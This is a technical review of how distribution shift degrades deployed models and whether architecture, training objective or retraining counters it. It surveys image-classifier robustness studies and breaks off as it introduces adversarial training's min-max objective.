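# Architecture, optimisation and retraining as responses to natural distribution shift in deployed models

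## Natural distribution shift and three responses to it

Developers fit a machine learning model to a sample of past data and then apply it to new cases. They usually test it on examples held back from the same sample, and this test is sound as long as new cases come from the same source in the same proportions. In practice, they seldom do. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, customers may change the words they use in reviews, or a lender may open in another state. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to, and it often makes models less accurate.

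An organisation that runs such a model can respond in three ways. It can change the model's architecture, or structure, for instance from a linear formula to a neural network. It can keep the architecture and change how it trains the model. It can also retrain the model on newly collected data. Retraining takes new labels and labour every time, whereas a more robust architecture or training method would take work only once. Whether either is enough without retraining depends on the kind of shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 image models with 19 methods, including architecture choice, and found that the best method varied by dataset and shift.

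### Kinds of shift

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which involve only unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which come from altering existing images to test a model. The distinction also applies to other kinds of data. If a hospital's model looks for tumour cells on stained tissue slides, slides from a second hospital whose equipment stains tissue a little differently are a natural shift. Slides from the first hospital become a synthetic shift if an engineer adds blur, random noise or adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes computed to make the model err. Synthetic shifts suit experiments because researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image, whereas they can't define the difference between two hospitals that way. For natural shift, Taori and colleagues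 measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy predicts.

A separate question is what has changed. Write x for the input (a patient's record, say), y for the label (whether the patient dies within 30 days), P for the distribution of the training data and Q for that of the later data. Any joint distribution factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

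In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so P(x) and Q(x) differ, but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward treats more patients over 80, but a patient with a given record has the same risk as before. In a concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of updated treatment guidelines. Once doctors treat a warning sign early, patients who show it die less often, so a model that learned the old association overestimates their risk.

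Real cases are harder to classify. The same article treats laboratory values that change because of a new instrument as a change in the inputs. But if the new instrument reads ten per cent high, a given reading now belongs to a healthier or sicker patient than before, so the relation between the recorded input and the label has also changed. Some writers add label shift, a change in the overall frequency of each label, P(y). Since the two factors above determine P(y), it can change only if at least one of them does.

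The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then applied it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. They decomposed the drop and attributed 89% of it to concept shift, a change in how income relates to the inputs. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Much of the apparent concept shift had come from omitting that variable.

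According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when later inputs fall outside the range of the training data, because there is no earlier relation between inputs and labels to compare with the new one. It is also impossible to prove from a finite sample which kind of shift caused a given loss of accuracy, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) states this limit for its own measures. The exact theoretical distinction between covariate and concept shift can therefore only be applied approximately to real datasets.

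### Ordinary training, AUROC and calibration

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The risk of a model f is its expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))], where the loss ℓ scores how wrong a prediction is. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimises the average over the n examples at hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

A mail provider uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM) when it fits a spam filter to minimise the average error on last year's messages, counting every mistake equally. That average does not include next year's messages.

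Many deployed models output probabilities, and their users care about both the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and calibration. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event. A model can lose its calibration while keeping its AUROC, since halving every predicted risk would make well-calibrated predictions too low without changing their ranking.

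Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed a hospital model that estimated which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. A ward team worked from a list of patients whose predicted risk was above a fixed threshold. AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. Over the same periods, the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predicted risks are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. Because the list depended on the size of the predicted risks, it was becoming less accurate while AUROC had hardly changed. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to newer outcomes without refitting the model, is the repair that takes the least work for this kind of fault.

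### The three responses in formal terms

An architecture determines a set of functions F and makes some of them easier to learn than others. Training searches F for a function that scores well on a dataset D. Changing the architecture replaces F. Changing the training method keeps F the same but changes which function the search finds. Retraining replaces D with data that include newer examples.

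"Training method" can refer to the training objective or the optimiser, which people often confuse. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, such as the average loss in ERM. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, which measure how the objective changes with each parameter, into parameter updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient; Adam also rescales the step for each parameter using a running record of its past gradients. An engineer can replace Adam with SGD and still minimise the same average loss.

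The vocabulary invites confusion. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has "optimisation" in its name, but what it changes is the objective. DRO methods, as Liu and colleagues describe them, optimise worst-case performance over a set of distributions. In symbols, they look for the f in F that minimises

max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(y, f(x))],

where U contains the distributions against which the designer wants to guard. Adversarial training also changes the objective: it replaces the loss at each input with the loss at the worst small perturbation of that input. Engineers commonly minimise either quantity with SGD or Adam. A good deal of work that people describe as changing the optimiser is of this sort, and its results carry no information about SGD against Adam.

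The boundary is sometimes unclear. With plain SGD, shrinking all parameters slightly at every step is equivalent to adding a penalty on their squared size to the objective. AdamW, a variant of Adam, also shrinks the parameters as part of its update rule, but this is not equivalent to such a simple penalty.

Many parameter settings of a large neural network fit the training data about equally well but disagree on inputs unlike any in the training set. The optimiser helps determine which of these settings training reaches, so it could in principle affect performance under shift even when it makes no difference to the ordinary test score. If only one function in F minimised the objective and every optimiser found it, the choice of optimiser would affect only speed.

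Measuring the effect of one of these choices requires holding the others constant. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) did this for architecture by training all their image models with Adam and all their text models with AdamW, using one loss for each task. They did not match the architectures for size, so it is not entirely clear whether structure or capacity explains the differences they found.

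### A worked example with two cells

In a simple example, a model's only input places each case in cell A or cell B. In the training data, cell A holds 80% of cases, where the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Cell B holds the other 20%, where the label is 1 with probability 0.2. The best rule predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and is wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 12% of cases. A rule that always predicts 1 is wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24%. The table gives the error of each rule before and after two changes.

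| Rule | Training data | Shares of A and B swap | P(y = 1) in B rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 in A, 0 in B | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| Always predict 1 | 24% | 66% | 14% |
| Always predict 0 | 76% | 34% | 86% |
| Best possible | 12% | 18% | 14% |

The swap is a pure covariate shift. Even the best possible classifier loses six points of accuracy, because cases in B are harder to predict and there are now more of them. An organisation that tracked only the error rate would see an increase that none of the three responses can reverse.

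The crude model's error rises from 24% to 66%, and 48 of those 66 points were avoidable. If its architecture cannot distinguish the cells, a richer architecture fixes the problem. If it can, but training penalises complexity by more than the 12 points of error that the distinction saves, the objective needs to change instead. Either change could have been made using the original data, before the shift. Retraining the crude architecture on the new data changes the best constant answer to 0, which lowers the error only to 34%.

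The last column is a concept shift. The shares stay the same, but the label in B is now 1 with probability 0.7. The frozen rule errs on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 22%, while a retrained model predicts 1 in both cells and errs on 14%. No amount of extra work on the old data could have produced the new rule, because most labels in B are 0 there. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that any attempt to tackle concept shift needs a later phase of learning that incorporates the change, possibly through new labelled examples. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise states that the main difficulty is that the original data may contain little information about the new distribution.

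Liu and colleagues' measure of relative regret separates the two situations. It is the deployed model's error on the new data divided by the lowest error that any function in the same set F could reach there, minus 1. For the rule that distinguishes the cells, relative regret is 0 after the swap (18/18 − 1) and 57% after the concept shift (22/14 − 1). AUROC would not show the gain from retraining here, because the frozen and retrained models both rank A above B and so both have an AUROC of 0.63. In a model this small, recalibrating the score for B from 0.2 to 0.7 would work as well as full retraining, though it needs the same newer outcomes.

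A worst-case objective can sometimes protect against concept shift without new labels, but it can also increase error on current cases. Suppose the designer guards against any probability between 0.2 and 0.9 in cell B. Predicting 0 there risks a total error of up to 26%, and predicting 1 risks up to 24%, so the robust rule predicts 1 everywhere. It errs on 24% of today's cases instead of 12%, and on 14% if the probability does rise to 0.7. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7, the same objective produces the ordinary rule and gives no added protection. The protection in the first case came from the designer's guess about the range, which is information about the labels that the training data do not contain.

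Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether the next model in a sequence could be constructed from models produced by successive periods of past data. They tried averaging the past parameters and continuing the recent trend in them, on six kinds of task that included news summarisation, satellite image classification and the sorting of academic papers. None of the methods consistently beat using the latest model. Updating the model did help on news data, where a language model trained once in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) in later months than one updated monthly.

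### How often models degrade

The most cited figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers paired four standard regression models (ridge regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) with 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. For each simulated deployment, they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year's data and tested it days or months later. They measured degradation as the mean squared error at the later date divided by the error at the time of training. They included only combinations that started with a good fit (R² between 0.7 and 0.9) and only datasets without abrupt changes.

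That last choice makes the result more striking, since the models aged on data that looked steady. But the 91% is the share of combinations judged to show a pattern of degradation, without an explicit threshold. It doesn't measure the size of the typical loss or estimate the share of deployed models that fail. The 128 combinations are also far from independent, because each dataset appears four times and 11 large American stocks move together. A ratio of squared errors can also rise just because prices do. If a stock's price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error quadruples. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, caution against reading the 91% as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. They treat degradation as a risk to watch for and would investigate its cause before retraining.

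Vela and colleagues went further and described the ageing of models as separate from drift in the data. This is hard to accept as stated, because a frozen model is a fixed function, so apart from chance its error can change only if the data do. Their results do support the narrower claim that the same drift can badly degrade one model but not another. On one of their datasets, the neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. This is a reason to take the choice of architecture seriously.

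Newer evidence from live use is consistent with the 2022 figure but comes from a much smaller sample. Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems within one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with their parameters and thresholds unchanged. In all four, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.07 and calibration worsened. The loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. The study excluded systems that the organisation had retrained during the period, so it cannot show how maintained models perform.

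Holzinger and Colletti measured decay over far longer spans. One of their tasks was to classify the sex of American high-school seniors from yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. All 21 of their image models did worse on portraits taken after their training data ended, losing between 7.1 and 13.9 percentage points of accuracy on average. The convolutional networks were the most accurate on their own period, at nearly 93%, but lost the most. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the best model at training time is often the least robust later. That conclusion needs some care when choosing a model, because the convolutional networks still classified about 79% of later portraits correctly, against about 62% for the simple network that lost the least. Their lead disappeared only at the widest gaps in time, as every model approached chance.

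Only new labels could repair the part of this decay that comes from concept shift. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy dropped by more than eight points, and attributed most of the drop to concept shift in 87% of them. However, nearly all of those pairs compare American states or cities, and all the data are tabular. The one comparison over time that they singled out, public health insurance coverage in 2010 and 2017, was mainly a covariate shift. They also expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label.

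The relation between inputs and labels sometimes changes fast. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier of Stack Exchange questions that was trained only once fell from an AUROC of about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. Chance is 0.5, so its ranking had become slightly worse than random, which suggests that the signals of engagement on the forum had changed, not just the mix of questions. Retraining every quarter recovered much of the loss, with a visible jump after each round.

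According to Vela and colleagues, an organisation that wants to copy that policy needs a signal for when to retrain, a reliable automatic procedure and constant access to recent true outcomes. The signal could come from a drift detector, a statistical test for changes in inputs, predictions or errors. The true outcome is available within days for forum engagement, but in Kopanitsa's hospitals a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks to reach the records. Support for automated retraining in healthcare still comes largely from retrospective and simulated studies, according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews.

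## Image classifiers on newly collected photographs: architecture and training data

A model that stays accurate without retraining would be very useful where true outcomes take weeks to arrive, as they did in Kopanitsa's hospitals. Image classification is a convenient field in which to look for one, because anyone can collect new photographs and check by eye what they show. Most of this work uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and a test set from the same source.

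Taori and colleagues tested 204 pretrained ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that were trained only on the ImageNet training set and did not aim at robustness. Another 86 had an explicit robustness intervention, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. These counts leave ten models unassigned. The 2020 study includes no vision transformers, which have since become the main rivals of convolutional networks.

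### The natural test sets

Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic, such as blur and noise, but seven are natural shifts. Five of these are shifts from ImageNet test images to newly collected images. The table gives the origin of each and r², which measures how well accuracy on the ImageNet test images predicted accuracy on the new images, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Test set | Origin of the images | Classes shared with ImageNet | r² |
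|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure | All 1,000 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a wide variety of scenes | 113 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from YouTube videos | 24 broad classes | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-A | Web images that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified | 200 | No single line fits |

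The remaining two natural shifts use the same videos differently. The ordinary score is accuracy on one chosen frame. For the shifted score, a model must also classify up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person, and a single mistake counts as a failure.

When a test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues compared it with ImageNet test images from the same classes. They used only test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. In an experiment they cite, people classified ImageNetV2 about as accurately as the original test images. In the two-cell example, even the best possible classifier lost accuracy when harder cases became more common. But if people find the new photographs no harder, the networks' loss is avoidable in principle. The shift is also not a concept shift, because the correct label for a given picture has stayed the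 same.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the measurement problem with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. Ranked by shifted accuracy, the second model is slightly better, but it has lost 14 points and the first has lost only 5. To separate the two effects, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

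ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is shifted accuracy, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. They obtain β by fitting a straight line to the standard models after transforming both accuracies with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point change means more.

Suppose that standard models with 80% accuracy on the original test set typically reach 68% on the new photographs, and those with 90% typically reach 80%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of 76 − 80 = −4 points.

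Effective robustness alone can reward a change that makes a model worse. If an engineer had produced the first model by modifying the second, effective robustness would have risen by 11 points while accuracy fell on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model after the intervention and f the model before it. Here τ is 75 − 76 = −1 point, so users would have been better off with the original. An intervention is useful in their sense only if both measures are positive, a test that most adversarially trained models in the study failed.

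*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, instead defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. The two imaginary models would score 0.94 and 0.84. This ratio needs no reference models, but it does not fully control for ordinary accuracy. On the line assumed above, a standard model at 80% has a ratio of 0.85 and one at 90% has a ratio of 0.89, so the more accurate model looks more robust even though both are on the line. The study reduces this problem by also comparing models at equal ordinary accuracy, using versions saved during training.

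### New architectures moved along the line

On ImageNetV2, a standard network's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy on the new photographs almost exactly. AlexNet (2012), with an ordinary accuracy of 56.5%, is 0.3 points below the line of predicted accuracy. VGG-16 (71.6%) is also 0.3 points below it, ResNet-152 (78.3%) is 0.3 above and EfficientNet-B5 (83.1%) is 0.2 above. From AlexNet to EfficientNet-B5, ordinary accuracy rose by more than 26 points, while effective robustness, the distance above or below the line, rose by about half a point. Hardly any standard network was more than one point from the line.

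The testbed also includes networks with an architectural change intended to make them more robust. Convolutional networks reduce an image's resolution in several steps, and some designers added a smoothing filter at these steps so that moving an object by a few pixels would change the output less. In ResNet-50, three versions of the filter raised ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to about 77%, and effective robustness from −0.8 points to between −0.5 and −0.1. In AlexNet, the same filters lowered effective robustness by about 0.1 points.

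Architecture does make a difference on new photographs. The line slopes upwards, so a network that does better on the old test set also does better on the new one, and its relative robustness is positive. But the newer architectures did not close the gap faster than their ordinary accuracy implied. Someone choosing among these standard networks for use on new photographs could have picked the one with the highest ordinary accuracy and ignored any separate claim about robustness.

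ImageNet-A behaves differently because its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 therefore score close to chance, while for more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute most of this change in slope to the selection of the images. A developer who looked only at this test set might credit a new architecture with a large gain in robustness.

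### More training data sometimes moved models above it

Among the more accurate networks, the main ones above the line were trained on much more data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5 points, and EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate network of all, reached 1.1 after training on 300 million images from an internal Google collection. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, a small improvement from more than 200 times as many images.

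A large training set did not guarantee effective robustness. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Some networks trained on the full ImageNet collection of nearly 22,000 classes did worse, the lowest at −1.35 points.

Taori and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, using between a half and a thirty-second of the images in one experiment and 500, 250 or 125 of the classes in another. Smaller training sets lowered ordinary accuracy, but the networks stayed on the line. Adding more of the same kind of data is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. They could come from greater variety, or they might appear only with datasets larger than ImageNet, which these experiments could not test.

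The developers added images from other sources before deployment, without knowing what the new photographs would look like. Unlike retraining on newer data, this approach needs no labels from the new setting, so it is attractive when those labels are slow or expensive to obtain. However, most of the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 remained.

### Transformers and convolutional networks under matched training

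Vision transformers offered architecture a new chance, since they differ from convolutional networks far more than those differ from one another. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small neighbourhood:

yᵢ = Σ_δ W_δ xᵢ₊δ.

Here xᵢ is the list of features at position i, and δ runs over a small window, often 3 × 3. The weights W are the same at every position. The design therefore assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

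A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and computes the output for each patch from all the others. In its simplest form, an attention layer is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

The vectors q, k and v are learned functions of each patch's features, and d is the length of q and k. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image's content, so a patch showing an ear can use information from one showing a tail at the other end of the picture. The layer assumes less about which parts of an image are related and has to learn more of this from data. A plausible benefit under shift is that the network can use an object's overall shape when its texture is unfamiliar.

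Early comparisons favoured transformers but did not isolate the effect of architecture, because they set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a transformer with about 86 million and trained the two differently. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 training passes through ImageNet, both models had an accuracy of about 77% on ordinary test images, but DeiT-S scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. DeiT-S also did better on images with synthetic corruptions and on stylised images, whose textures an algorithm has replaced.

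Bai and colleagues then tried to close the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S on ImageNet-A by changing how ResNet-50 was trained. Using the transformer's complete training recipe raised ResNet-50's score to 4.5%, and the best recipe they found raised it to 6.3%. When they trained ResNet-50 to reproduce DeiT-S's outputs, it matched the transformer's ordinary accuracy but scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained in the same way on ResNet-50's outputs scored 10.9%, far above the ResNet-50 it learned from. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the attention-based architecture.

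The experiments are careful, but the test sets are not well suited to the conclusion. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage that a transformer does not share. The other two test sets are synthetic, and Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). The gap on ImageNet-A was also smaller against a larger convolutional network. After 300 passes, DeiT-S scored 19.2% and a ResNet-101 of similar ordinary accuracy scored 17.6%, although the ResNet-101 had about twice as many parameters. A larger transformer and a ResNet-200 differed by 4.1 points.

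Two of the same researchers soon helped to overturn the claim about attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained all their models with one recipe, kept computation close to that of DeiT-S, and gave convolutional networks transformer features other than attention. Their tests included two sets of unmodified images, one of sketches and one of renditions of the ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures. The table shows some results, in per cent. "Modern CNN" is a ResNet with a newer type of building block, and "patches" means that it also cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches at the start, as a transformer does.

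| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Renditions | Sketches | Stylised images | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 9.9 | 51.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 42.8 |
| Modern CNN | 79.7 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 12.9 | 47.9 |
| Modern CNN with patches | 77.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 17.0 | 43.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe their modern convolutional networks as still less robust than DeiT-S before any further change, but their results support this only on the two synthetic tests. On the two natural shifts, renditions and sketches, DeiT-S did better than an older convolutional design. The newer network in the third row was already ahead of DeiT-S on both, at almost the same ordinary accuracy.

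Patches raised accuracy on renditions by 1.7 points and on sketches by 1.2, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. Larger convolution windows, up to about 11 × 11, also helped, though the gains levelled off. The third change was to remove most of the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, and the results depended heavily on which ones were kept. In one network, keeping only the first of three activations in each block raised accuracy on renditions from 42.5% to 45.9%, but keeping only the last lowered ordinary accuracy from 79.6% to 68.8%. The final convolutional network combined all three changes and beat DeiT-S by 4.0 points on renditions and 3.9 on sketches.

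These results qualify the finding that architectures only move models along a line. The patches improved accuracy on shifted images while accuracy on ordinary images fell, but on an upward-sloping line the two would rise or fall together. However, renditions and sketches differ from photographs far more than sets of photographs differ from each other, and Wang and colleagues did not test on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Their best network classified only a third of the sketches correctly.

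### Architecture in 31,000 fine-tuned models

Many developers download an image model already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied this practice in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, using nine architectures and more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training and ordinary testing and the other, which had the same classes, for the shifted test. The pairs ranged from clip art and sketches to wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

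The straight line appeared in only some of the pairs. In others, networks with nearly identical ordinary accuracy, often close to 100%, had very different shifted accuracy, so the ordinary test could not identify the best one. In a third group, every network failed on the shifted data regardless of its ordinary accuracy. The rest, including one pair of wildlife camera locations, showed no clear relation. Higher ordinary accuracy was never systematically associated with lower shifted accuracy, and on average it was the best predictor of shifted accuracy available from the original data alone. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset was a better predictor. For a hospital group choosing between models, this would mean testing candidates at a site that supplied no training data, even if the chosen model will be used at another.

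DeiT had the lowest average error on shifted data, 36.4%, and DenseNet-169 the highest, 44.3%. The most informative comparison is between the transformer ViT-B and ResNet-50, because both had an ordinary error of 12.4%. On shifted data, ViT-B's error was 38.4% and ResNet-50's was 40.6%, a difference of 2.2 points. However, ViT-B had also been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and the original training of the nine networks differed in other ways. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that architecture can make a difference but that these confounders prevent a firm answer. Average error rose by between 26 and 30 points for all nine architectures, much more than the eight-point spread between the best and worst.

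### Pretraining and new cameras

The first stage of such training, before fine-tuning, is called pretraining. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined how it affects performance under a shift that a deployed system could easily encounter. The task, iWildCam, is to identify 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras in the wild. The ordinary test uses the same cameras as the training data on different days, and the shifted test uses other cameras. Among networks with the same score on familiar cameras, those with ImageNet pretraining do better on new cameras than those trained only on the 129,000 wildlife images.

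Ramanujan and colleagues changed one property of the pretraining data at a time. The number of images mattered most. As few as 25,000 images gave a clear gain, whereas 5,000 gave roughly none. With the total fixed at 60,000, using more classes or more images per class made no difference. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet labels into five broad ones reduced the benefit but did not remove it. Artificial fractal images also helped, but much less than natural-looking images, even when there were ten times as many.

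Architecture mattered little. The researchers fitted one line to ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, AlexNet and MobileNet models with the same pretraining, and most architectures showed no consistent pattern in how their models scattered around it. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' result on a different task, but the main comparison again includes no transformers.

The effect of quantity appears to contradict Taori and colleagues, who reduced the ImageNet training set without changing effective robustness. However, they removed images from the only training set, which came from the same source as the ordinary test, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues removed images from an additional source and left the wildlife data intact. One possible explanation is that data from outside the task improve robustness, while more data from inside it mostly improve ordinary accuracy, but neither experiment tests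 this directly.

Pretraining also costs developers less than assembling billion-image collections, because a pretrained network that is free to download brings most of the benefit on new cameras. That benefit is measured against training from scratch, which few developers would now choose, so a team that already starts from a pretrained network gains nothing further.

### CLIP and the images in its training data

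The best-known models above the line belong to the CLIP family, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from images and their captions on the web. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the two lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the one closest to the image. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification.

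In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) describe models above the line as exceptionally rare. They list a few ways to obtain them: removing some of a network's weights, altering the training images to imitate the expected shift, or pretraining on larger and more varied data and then fine-tuning little or not at all. Averaging the parameters of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version also works, and they studied 33 such blends of CLIP. They measured how steady each model's predictions stayed when they changed the strength of an image's coarse and fine patterns but preserved its outlines. This steadiness tracked the CLIP blends' robustness much better than ordinary accuracy did, but no single measure consistently explained robustness best across all the models and shifts.

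CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet network in its training objective, its training data and often its architecture, so its success alone cannot show which of these is responsible. Ramanujan and colleagues cite three earlier studies for the view that training data influence robustness more than training method or architecture, and their own wildlife experiments also suggest this.

If data are responsible, there are two possible reasons, with different implications for later use. Varied data may teach a network features that still work under unfamiliar conditions, or a large web collection may already contain images like those in the shifted test, so that the test is not much of a shift for that model. Taori and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 about the Instagram networks. On renditions, models with extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, compared with about 2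 on ImageNetV2, but nobody outside the company could tell how many paintings and drawings the Instagram collection contained. Some networks trained with 100 million photographs from another collection gained almost nothing on renditions. Both observations fit the second explanation but don't establish it.

In the wildlife experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained some networks only on ImageNet's 600 object classes and others only on its 400 animal classes. The two groups were about equally robust on animals seen by new cameras. Stray animals in the object images are unlikely to explain this result, because only 1.1% of 20,000 ImageNet images checked with multiple labels contained both an animal and an object class. The pretraining images evidently did not have to resemble the test images to produce this gain in robustness, though similarity could still account for much of the far larger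 gain on renditions.

Training data that cover future conditions help protect a deployed model, however that coverage came about. But a benchmark score that depends on such coverage is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in conditions the data omit. A network that does well on sketches because it was trained on millions of them may have no special advantage on images from a new type of medical scanner absent from its training data.

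### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that architecture matters less in some respects and that its effect is harder to isolate in others. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts of adjustable strength, such as a gradual change towards a cartoon or painting style. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, did better than basic vision transformers of similar size, which contradicts any general advantage of attention. It was less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a more modern training recipe, despite having higher ordinary accuracy. This is an exception to the rule that more accurate models also do better under shift, but it doesn't show whether the transformer's structure or its training recipe was responsible. Larger models were generally more robust, partly because their ordinary accuracy was higher, which fits the rule. These tests use controlled changes of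 style, so they are only indirect evidence about newly collected photographs.

On Holzinger and Colletti's yearbook portraits, a natural shift, the convolutional networks lost the most accuracy and a simple network the least. But the simple network started near 69% and the convolutional networks near 93%. Guessing between two classes gives about 50%, so the simple network had much less accuracy to lose. The convolutional networks lost roughly 14 of their 43 points above chance and the simple network 7 of its 19, about a third in each case, so the simple network was no more robust by this measure.

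## Adversarial training and smooth classifiers on natural shifts

Instead of changing the architecture, a developer can change the training objective, for example by adopting adversarial training. Researchers developed this method to defend against deliberate tampering with inputs. It may or may not also help with natural shifts, such as a change of camera or hospital.

### The min-max objective

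Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, and S is the set of perturbations δ that the model should withstand. For images, S usually contains all perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, given the current parameters. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. If ε is 0, the objective is the same as in ERM.

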